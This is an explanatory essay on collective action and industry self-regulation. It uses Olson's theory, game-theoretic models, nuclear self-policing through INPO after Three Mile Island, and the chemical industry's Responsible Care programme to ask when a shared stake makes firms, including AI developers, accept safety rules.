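# Whether shared interest in a common institution makes actors accept safety constraints

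## What a common stake is, and why it does not guarantee compliance

A shared institution is a lasting body or set of rules that several actors depend on and none controls alone, such as a nuclear regulator, a trade association, an arms treaty or a country's courts. The actors may be people, firms or states. An actor's stake in the institution is what it would lose if the institution failed or shut it out. For example, an airline's stake in the body that certifies aircraft is nearly its whole business, because it cannot fly without a certificate.

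Many of these institutions impose safety constraints, which are rules that limit what an actor may do or require burdensome precautions to prevent harm. Actors with a large common stake often don't accept such rules, even though all of them lose if the harm occurs. Economists and political scientists have spent some sixty years working out why, and when such actors do accept them. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where competing companies and rival governments all stand to lose from a serious accident.

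Accepting a rule can mean endorsing it, joining an agreement to follow it, or complying with it. Take an apartment building in which every flat has its own gas boiler. A leak in one flat endangers everybody, so the residents' association proposes that each household pay for a yearly inspection. A resident endorses the rule when she calls it a sensible idea at the meeting, joins when she signs the association's agreement, and complies when she books and pays the engineer, even in a year when money is short and nobody is likely to check. Many people do the first two but not the last, so a signature is weak evidence that someone will comply. The same caution applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary AI safety commitments that has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

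### Why people with a common interest may not act on it

The best-known explanation of the gap between sharing an interest and acting on it is the economist Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It argues that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists at the time commonly assumed that they would, much as one person acts to further his own interest.

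Olson's reason is that any goal a group shares is a collective good for that group, meaning that nobody can feasibly withhold it from some members once others have it. An industry's reputation for safety fits this definition well, because careless firms benefit from it along with careful ones. All the members want the good, but each would rather the others provided it.

Olson compared this with a competitive market. Every wheat farmer wants a high price, but each also gains by growing more wheat, so output rises and the price falls. A farmer who held back alone would get the same low price and have less to sell. Olson used the example of the state to argue that loyalty does not solve the problem. Citizens depend on law and order for nearly everything they do, and patriotism is a powerful motive, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions instead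 of taxes.

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without doing one's own share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the temptation arises: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member probably loses more by contributing than he gets back from his own contribution; and one member's choice has little effect on what the others do. The contribution can be money, or it can be restraint, as when a factory limits its pollution. If everyone free-rides, nobody produces the good, so nobody benefits.

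Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so a member can stop contributing without causing others to stop. This is less true in small groups, as the philosopher David Hume had seen in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together because each knows that the project ends if he fails to do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

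### Five firms and one precaution

A simple calculation shows how firms with a real common interest can still fail to act. Suppose five firms run similar plants. An accident at any one of them costs every firm $20 million, because customers leave and regulators close plants across the industry. Two accidents cost twice as much as one. Each firm can pay $5 million for a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident at its own plant by 10 percentage points.

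For the group this is a bargain. Ten percentage points off a loss of 20 is worth 2 to each firm, so one precaution saves the five firms 10 in all, twice what it costs. But the firm that pays the 5 gets back only 2. Counting from a situation in which nobody takes the precaution, these are the gains to a single firm:

| Other firms that take the precaution | Gain if this firm takes it | Gain if it does not |
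|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

A firm is 3 better off without the precaution, whatever the others do. If each firm decides for itself, none takes the precaution and each ends with 0, although each would have had 5 if all five had taken it. A bigger stake does not necessarily help. If an accident cost each firm 40 instead of 20, the precaution would be worth 4 to the firm that took it, still less than its price of 5. The loss per firm would have to exceed 50 before any firm took the precaution on its own.

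Olson stated the condition in general form. Let C be the cost of providing the good, V the value of the good to the whole group, and F the fraction of that value that goes to one member. The member will provide the good without help if F × V is greater than C, that is, if F is greater than C/V. Here C/V is 5/10, or one half, while each firm's fraction is only one fifth.

This is why group size matters. As a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and organising the members costs more. It is also why a group with one dominant member does better than a group of equals. If an accident instead cost one large firm 60 and four small firms 10 each, the total would still be 100. But the large firm would save 6 by spending 5, so it would buy the precaution. It would even gain by paying for the precaution at the other four plants, spending 25 in all to save 30. Each small firm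 would then gain 5 and pay nothing.

Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he meant no moral judgment. The large firm has little leverage because it would mainly hurt itself if it stopped paying. The group also still gets less safety than it should. For example, a further precaution that cost 7 and cut the risk by another 10 points would save the group 10, but the large firm would save only 6 and would not buy it. Olson thought the same logic could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the burden in NATO and the United Nations.

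Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. A "latent" group has so many members that no one's contribution noticeably affects anyone else. Latent groups act only if members face what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether the individual has contributed. Five equal firms fall in between. None will pay for the precaution alone, but each can see what the others do, and a firm may keep taking the precaution because it expects the others to stop if it stops. Olson thought such "intermediate" groups might or might not succeed, and that they need at least some tacit coordination to do so. The example's result of zero therefore holds when firms decide independently, but not necessarily in every industry with five firms.

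A selective incentive would solve this problem. If skipping the precaution always brings a fine of 4, each firm does better by 1 if it takes the precaution, whatever the others do. An insurance discount of 4 for firms that take it has the same effect. If inspectors catch only half of those who skip, the fine has to be more than 6. Someone also has to pay the inspectors, whose work benefits every firm, including those that don't help fund it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that penalties replace one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, because policing uses resources that the group could have kept if its members contributed willingly.

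Olson's conclusion about large groups is probably too strong as a description of actual people. Most of us care what others think of us and would rather not be cheats, which makes us more willing to contribute, though experiments find that this effect weakens as groups grow. But people also hate to be the "sucker" whose effort others exploit, and may refuse to contribute even when contributing would benefit them. Since the 1990s, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her collaborators have documented communities that, under particular conditions, manage common resources without state regulation or private ownership. These cases are consistent with Olson's main point that a common interest alone is not enough to make people contribute.

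### Three problems that look alike

Actors can fail to keep a common rule for reasons other than free-riding. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes several situations that are easy to confuse from outside. In the tables below, firms A and B choose at the same time, and each cell ranks the outcome for A and then for B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rankings come from Aggarwal and Dupont's *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, which uses prisoners, hunters and spouses instead of firms.

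The five-firm example is a prisoner's dilemma with more players. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate rooms. Each can shorten his own sentence by confessing, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to skip whether B complies (4 rather than 3) or skips (2 rather than 1). Trust would not change this, because even a firm certain that its rival would comply would gain by skipping.

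In an assurance problem, each actor will comply if it is sure the others will, and not otherwise. Aggarwal and Dupont illustrate this with two hunters waiting for a stag. The hunters can only catch the stag together, but either can give up and shoot a hare, and the shot will keep the stag in hiding.

| Assurance problem | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

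Now mutual compliance is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to leave it. They can still end up at 2, 2 if each doubts that the other will comply. Safety rules can have this payoff structure when one actor's lapse wastes everyone else's effort.

Finally, actors may agree that they need a common rule but disagree about which one. For example, two firms may both want a single standard test for their equipment, but each may prefer the test it already uses.

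| Dispute over the rule | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's test** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses B's test** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Neither firm wants to cheat. The danger is that both hold out for their own test and end up with no standard at all.

These problems call for different institutions. Stein (1982) made this argument about agreements between states in *Coordination and collaboration*. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties need a way to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a dispute over rules, they only need to settle on one. The agreement then enforces itself, because anyone who departs from it is immediately worse off, like a driver who ignores a traffic light. In an assurance problem, it can be enough for each party to learn what the others want, as in Stein's example of the extradition treaty. In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin similarly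 inferred that multilateral organisation should suit coordination problems but should not be an efficient solution where states are tempted to cheat.

Confusing an assurance problem with a prisoner's dilemma can lead to the wrong remedy. An industry body that only publishes which firms have complied may be enough to solve an assurance problem, but in a prisoner's dilemma every firm would still have a reason not to comply.

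Institutions can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, which is easier to solve but still doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the example of the five equal firms, an insurer could offer each firm a discount worth 4, but only if all five take the precaution. A firm whose four rivals have taken it would then get 9 by taking it too and 8 by skipping it. If even one rival skips it, the firm still does better to skip it as well.

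Some theorists hold that cooperation can emerge in a prisoner's dilemma without any agreement, provided that the same parties play repeatedly. Stein doubted that this helps states much. The game has to continue indefinitely, but states can disappear, and the stakes are often so high that no state will risk being exploited. Firms in a settled industry are probably better placed to cooperate this way, at least while none of them expects to win the whole market.

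AI developers face more than one of these problems at once. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarises his review with Seth Baum, contrasts developing common platforms, where interests mostly align, with races to be first, where what is good for one developer may be bad for everyone. The review considers government regulation, private markets and self-organisation as remedies, and concludes that none of them works for the whole range of problems.

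Actors need a reason to comply beyond a common interest. One may be that others' failures can hurt them. If a rival's accident can ruin a firm, the firm has reason to watch its rival and press it to be careful. Membership may also bring benefits that an actor loses by breaking the rules, such as insurance, a market or a good reputation. Actors may also comply once they can see that most others do and that cheats are punished. People who had a say in the rules may keep them even when nobody is watching, because they regard the rules as fair or as their own.

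## When one firm's accident harms the whole industry: nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other American utilities played no part in the accident, but it threatened their plants too. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his counterparts that every company with a reactor licence was a hostage of every other.

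In the five-firm example, each firm could only choose whether to buy a precaution for itself. Real firms can also inspect a rival's plant, embarrass its managers or make its insurance more expensive. Such policing also has a free-rider problem, but American nuclear operators went unusually far in overcoming it, largely because an accident at one plant can do so much harm to all the other operators.

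### How one accident reaches every operator

Households can't tell which power station their electricity comes from, and a country can make electricity without reactors. People who lose confidence in one plant may therefore turn against all of them. Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors. Taylor and Wolak think banks have lacked this reason to restrain one another, because the belief that the economy needs banks limits how severely the public can punish the whole industry.

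Regulators also tend to respond to one firm's accident with rules for everyone. After a large fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its fire regulations. After Three Mile Island, it required every site to carry insurance for its own clean-up, now at least $1.06 billion. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), explain that a common policy is easier to administer and that regulators often can't tell careful firms from careless ones. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which producers had contributed to them.

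The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a third channel, because it makes operators pay directly for one another's accidents. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance against claims from the public. If the damage exceeds that, every operator pays an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The site's insurance, the payments for the 95 reactors in the pool and a possible 5% surcharge make about $16.3 billion available for one accident.

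Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners share the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors in other states would owe $1 billion for an accident it did not cause. The payments would take just over four years, because they are limited to $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

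The operator responsible for the accident would pay the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else, so the pool gives operators a reason to watch one another but also spreads the cost of each operator's carelessness. The industry owes nothing beyond the $16.3 billion unless Congress decides otherwise, and critics call this limit an unjustified subsidy. Fukushima has cost the public more than $90 billion, while the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the plant's own coverage.

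Operators also share the cost of damage to the plants themselves through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer whose policyholders are its members. Only NEIL currently sells the clean-up insurance that the NRC requires. If its funds run short, it can charge members up to ten times their annual premium. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas plant lists a premium of $4,785,000 and a maximum extra charge of $47,850,000. As of 2019, NEIL had never used this power (Captive International, 2019).

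### Inspection by rivals

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body that sets and polices rules for its own members. Its founders considered a board of outsiders but feared that the industry would not accept its authority, so they filled the board with chief executives of nuclear utilities. Membership is legally voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. In the talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes this partly to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory in practice and partly to a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power. Members' dues pay for the inspectors, so no utility benefits from the policing for free.

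INPO's inspection teams include staff on loan from other utilities. They assess workers' knowledge and performance, the condition of the equipment, the quality of procedures and the performance of management. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the company's managers. It had carried out more than 1,200 of these inspections by August 2010, an average of more than 16 per plant.

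INPO grades each plant from one (best) to five. Once a year its president shows the grades, company by company, to a closed meeting of all the chief executives. One chief executive told Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, that those with ones were visibly proud, while those with fours and fives sat through a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". According to a 2010 report in Claims Journal, attendance is compulsory, and executives with poor plants have to explain to their peers what they are doing about them.

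The grades stay inside the industry, and even fewer people read the detailed reports. INPO at first sent each report to all its members, hoping to shame the worst performers. But chief executives worried about what the reports might reveal, and the inspectors toned down their language. INPO now sends each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis believes this has made discussion of problems more candid.

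A bad grade can also cost money. Ellis lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds its members to account, and Camacho reports that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. INPO can't shut a plant, but the NRC can. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit operators' training programmes.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a hard test of this system. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) tells the story, which Taylor and Wolak retell. INPO's inspectors found that the plant's managers were unwilling to enforce standards, that head office gave little support for change and that old company habits hindered it. They found serious problems again twelve months later. INPO's president eventually sent the company's chief executive a stern letter and met privately with him and his colleagues, but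 the next inspection still found many faults.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. An industry panel formed by INPO harshly criticised the company's senior management. In 1988 the board of directors pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

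INPO gets a little too much credit for the change of management at Peach Bottom, which industry observers often cite as the first proof that it could get its recommendations followed. Inspections, a letter and a private meeting had failed to change the plant, and the managers left only after the regulator had closed it. By then the company was losing money every day, so its directors had good reason to listen. INPO probably helped convince them that the fault lay with senior management, a judgment that is hard for directors to dismiss when it comes from others in the same business.

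### Did plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. Their capacity factor (actual output as a share of the maximum possible) was below 50% in the early 1970s. One year after Three Mile Island it was about 60%, and in 2010 it was almost 91%. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so operators rarely stop them except for refuelling, repairs or faults. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell significantly after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst before. From 1996 to 2009, the average reactor had 0.86 unplanned shutdowns or power changes a year.

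The United States has had no major reactor accident since 1979, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a mid-1990s report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight. If that estimate was right, the country still had about an even chance of going those twenty years without one.

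It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident. Capacity factors were already rising before INPO existed, and plants had fewer unplanned shutdowns as their operators gained experience. The 1996 study found that the decline in shutdowns sped up after Three Mile Island, so experience probably does not fully explain it, but the timing fits the NRC's reforms as well as INPO's. Researchers also cannot compare members with non-members, because every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

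Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at those reactors with changes at reactors that regulated utilities kept.

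| Safety measure | Change after transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The estimates in the middle column are imprecise, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level. Transferred reactors ran more of the time and so had more chances to go wrong. The right-hand column adjusts for this, and its estimates for shutdowns and enforcement are significant. Her published article, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), also concludes that safety improved.

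Hausman's explanation rests mainly on each owner's own revenue rather than the fate of the industry. An owner that sells at market prices loses a lot of money whenever its reactor stops, and much of the maintenance that keeps a reactor running also makes it safer. She also checked whether companies with more reactors had better records, since they have more to lose from a scandal at any one of them, and generally found no effect. Her results suggest that part of the industry's good record comes from each owner's private interest in steady output. That interest gives owners less reason to invest in safety where it doesn't help output, as perhaps with guarding a site or storing used fuel, unless the NRC enforces its rules. The results don't show that INPO was unimportant, because it inspected both groups of plants and its influence would largely cancel out in the comparison.

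### The case against secrecy and a weak regulator

Because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, the people who live beside a plant may not know that it has earned a five, even when every nuclear chief executive in the country does. Outsiders also can't check whether INPO is strict enough with the utilities that fund it. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. INPO argues that inspectors write frankly only when few people will read their reports, and its early experience supports this. But those early reports went only to other utilities, so they don't show what would happen if INPO published only the grade.

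Secrecy matters more if the public regulator is weak, as POGO argued it was. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had not made, some of them for problems the NRC had listed as "resolved" as far back as 1978. The NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to do anything. At 80 reactors, a material meant to protect vital equipment from fire turned out to be flammable, and operators posted people to watch for fires instead of replacing it. NRC inspectors told the agency's inspector general that their superiors had discouraged them from finding violations.

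Some of these figures are weaker evidence than POGO claimed. The NRC can close an issue because further study shows that no change is needed, so a closed issue wasn't necessarily neglected. The 76 missing improvements are harder to excuse, since the NRC had already decided on them. INPO had been inspecting these plants for more than a decade by then, so the missing improvements also show a limit of peer pressure. Operators may press a laggard to match the rest of the industry, but they have less reason to press for an expensive repair that nearly all of them would have to make.

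### Chemical firms after Bhopal

Barnett and King measured how much one firm's accident harms others in the American chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers at other companies said the public saw all chemical plants differently afterwards. Insurers also changed their view, and some became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, however harmless.

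The study covers 735 firms and 92 smaller accidents that each injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. For every accident, Barnett and King estimated how each firm's share price would normally have moved with the market, and compared this estimate with the actual movement over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1%, as much as the firms responsible for the accidents lost on average over the whole period.

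From 1990, when the industry's trade association began implementing its Responsible Care safety programme, the loss to other firms from an accident became negligible. This was because accidents at member firms now did less damage to the rest of the industry. Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident. In effect, members took on the burden of producing a benefit for the whole industry, which Olson's theory predicts firms will avoid doing.

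Earlier studies had found that members of the programme did not cut pollution any faster than non-members. Barnett and King think the improvement came instead from members reassuring the public, by opening their plants to visitors, explaining the risks and responding together after accidents. They did not observe this directly, and accidents explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in share prices that they studied. They did test another explanation, that memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no sign of it. If they are right, firms can protect a shared reputation without making their plants safer. Fear of another firm's accident gives firms a reason to limit the damage to themselves, and better public relations may be a cheaper way to do that than better safety equipment.

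Even firms that want to improve safety may give up if they doubt that the others will do the same. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, describes an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, which depends mainly on the worst performer. A careful firm therefore gains little from its care if another firm is reckless. This is close to the assurance problem of the two hunters, and INPO's inspections may help by showing each operator that the others are doing their part.

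### When firms stop policing one another

Firms have a reason to police each other only while outsiders treat them alike. If customers and regulators can tell a safe firm from a dangerous one, the safe firm has little to fear from its rival's accident and may even win its customers. One benefit is that the dangerous firm then bears more of the consequences of its own failures, but its rivals have little reason to inspect its plants. Publishing INPO's grades could lead local residents to put more pressure on the worst plants, but it could also make the best operators worry less about those plants.

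The threat is also weak when the damage appears late. Barnett and King cite the economist Jean Tirole's theory of collective reputation, in which newcomers to a group suffer for the misdeeds of members who left long ago. Conversely, a manager who saves money on maintenance may be gone before anything breaks. Hausman raises a similar worry that an owner about to close its reactor has few future profits to protect and may skip a costly repair.

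A large enough immediate gain can outweigh the fear of an accident, even at a plant with decades of operation left. Taylor and Wolak note that wholesale electricity reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in Texas in the summer of 2011, when the usual price was $50 to $60. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt plant would earn around $40,000 over its running costs in an ordinary hour and nearly $3 million in an hour at the peak price. At that price, an owner with doubts about a pump would be strongly tempted to wait a day before shutting down.

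Competition between firms makes this worse. In a talk subtitled "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?", Ellis points out that American nuclear utilities were mostly regional companies that competed little, used almost identical technology and had few secrets from each other. They could let another utility's engineers walk through the plant. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil and gas companies set up a similar body, but those companies compete for the same fields and guard their methods.

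Small firms also have less to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects AI developers to share the blame for one another's accidents, and also discusses firms whose assets could not cover the harm they might cause. Bankruptcy limits what such a firm can lose, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

Nuclear power now has newcomers of this kind. Camacho reports that by April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo said it hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. Most of the companies exploring new reactors have never built one, so they have no fleet that an accident elsewhere could close. Reactors below 100 megawatts are also exempt from the shared Price-Anderson charge. Their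 total liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays whatever their insurance doesn't cover up to that cap. The established utilities would still suffer if one of these reactors had a serious accident. The NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which developed among utilities that all belong to INPO.

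## What membership offers, and who joins in order to look safe

A chemical firm benefits when its industry's reputation improves, even if it has done nothing to help. An institution can give firms a stronger reason to comply if it offers members a benefit outsiders lack and can withdraw it from members who break the rules. The benefit may be a label that customers trust, access to a market or a licence to operate. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, call such institutions clubs, a term from the economist James Buchanan. They give the example of Ford, which has required its suppliers to obtain an environmental certificate. A supplier without one risks losing Ford as a customer.

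Much of what an industry body does for its members also benefits firms that don't belong to it. Nash, who studies trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms can enjoy the results of an association's lobbying without joining.

### When joining pays, and when complying does

A firm can stay outside the institution, join and comply, or join and secretly cheat. Staying outside has a payoff of 0. Let V be the value of membership, C the cost of compliance and F the loss from a sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Inspectors sometimes make mistakes, so they sanction a cheating firm with probability p and a compliant firm with probability q.

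An honest member gets the value of membership, pays for compliance and occasionally suffers a sanction it did not deserve. On average it ends up with V − C − qF, so honest membership beats staying outside if

V − C − qF > 0.

A cheat saves the cost of compliance. It may also make an extra gain G, for example by selling a product earlier than the rules allow, but it has to spend H on hiding what it does. On average it ends up with V + G − H − pF. Complying is better than cheating if V − C − qF is greater than this. V appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

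(p − q)F > G + C − H.

The left side is how much more punishment a cheat can expect than an honest firm, and the right side is the gain from cheating. Because V has dropped out, a more valuable label attracts more members but does not make them more honest unless cheats risk losing it.

Suppose that, in billions of dollars, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, and that inspectors sanction half the cheats (p = 0.50) and 6% of the honest firms (q = 0.06). These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real institution. Complying beats cheating if F is above 0.45/0.44, or about 1.02. Honest membership beats staying outside if F is below 0.28/0.06, or about 4.67.

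| Sanction (F) | Join and comply | Join and cheat | Stay outside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0 | Cheat |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0 | Comply |
| 5.0 | −0.02 | −1.77 | 0 | Stay outside |

Honest firms worry about wrongful punishment, so a sanction can be too harsh as well as too mild. Expulsion alone would be too mild here, because a firm that stands to lose only the 0.48 that membership is worth does better to cheat and risk being expelled. Membership would have to be worth more than 1.02 for the threat of expulsion to keep firms honest.

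If inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats instead of half, the sanction has to exceed 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37, before complying is the better choice. At a sanction of 1.5, which was enough before, a cheat now gets about 0.36 and an honest firm still gets 0.19. If the chance of catching a cheat falls below about 16%, no sanction works, because any sanction large enough to deter cheats would also drive honest firms away. Wrongly sanctioning fewer honest firms lowers the minimum workable sanction and raises the maximum. If inspectors catch half of cheats and wrongly sanction 3% of honest firms instead of 6%, the workable range widens to between 0.96 and 9.33.

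The value of membership can also depend on how many others belong. Suppose a safety label is worth 0.80 if the whole industry has it and proportionally less if only part does, so it is worth 0.48 when 60% belongs. With a sanction of 1.5, honest membership is then worthwhile only if more than about 36% of the industry belongs. Below that level, each firm waits for others to join, as in an assurance problem. But Potoski and Prakash note that if every firm has the label, it no longer helps customers pick out the good ones.

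### Responsible Care without penalties

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in polls, people did not distinguish between companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

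The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It required companies to carry out certain activities and employ certain specialists, but each company set its own targets. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but after ten years it had expelled none.

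In terms of the second condition, the expected sanction was close to zero, so a purely profit-seeking firm would have complied only where the rules cost it almost nothing. Some scholars still expected the programme to work, because members might shame laggards, come to share new values or teach one another better methods.

King and Lenox (2000) tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, using the reports that American plants must file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate. They then averaged the results for each firm.

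Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that mainly made chemicals were the most likely to belong in 1990. This fits Olson's theory, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others of their kind and firms in dirtier lines of business were also more likely to belong.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace quickened after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined.

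The gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in a test that allowed for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not greatly reduce its members' pollution, but weaker evidence that it made it worse.

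Comparing members with non-members can mislead when those who join would have behaved differently from the rest even without the rule (a selection effect). A useless programme looks effective if clean firms join, and a useful one can look harmful if the firms that join find it hard to cut pollution.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used conditions at a firm's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey may lead Dow to join the programme, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change how it runs the Louisiana plant. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed at one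 plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the others.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates point to fewer accidents.

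One likely reason for the difference is that an accident can destroy a company's own equipment and injure its workers, so it has reason to follow advice on preventing accidents even if nobody checks. Routine emissions mostly harm other people. King and Lenox similarly argue that members of a fishing community suffer directly from overfishing, whereas pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation.

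### Why poor performers may join first

A safety label can be worth more to a firm with a bad record than to one with a good record, because campaigners and regulators are more likely to pursue it. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed the industry's accepted practice and so was not negligent. King and Lenox compare this protection to insurance. They also describe a shared code as a "smoke screen", because without one, firms would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could use those differences to identify the worst.

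With the earlier figures, a rule can keep most members honest and still attract cheats. Suppose a firm with old equipment would have to spend 0.60 to comply, while an ordinary firm spends 0.20. The label is worth only 0.48, so honest membership is never worthwhile for the firm with old equipment. But if the sanction is 1.2, that firm gains 0.13 on average by joining and cheating, which is better than staying outside. An ordinary firm gains 0.21 by complying under the same sanction, so it joins and complies, and outsiders see the same label on both firms. The sanction has to exceed 1.46 to keep the firm with old equipment out, and it has to be higher still if the label is worth more to that firm than to others.

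As more poor performers join, customers learn less from the label, and the firms that paid for real improvements get less in return. This could lead careful firms to leave.

Some evidence suggests that firms joined Responsible Care to hide their pollution, but it is not conclusive. Companies had to accept the programme to stay in the trade association, and many probably belonged for its lobbying. King and Lenox found that firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than those that stayed outside, which fits the theory. But the firms that left were dirtier too, and dirty firms did not rush to join, nor clean firms to leave. Poor performers also had an honest reason to join, since they had the most to learn from other members. And some members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

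### What an outside audit can check

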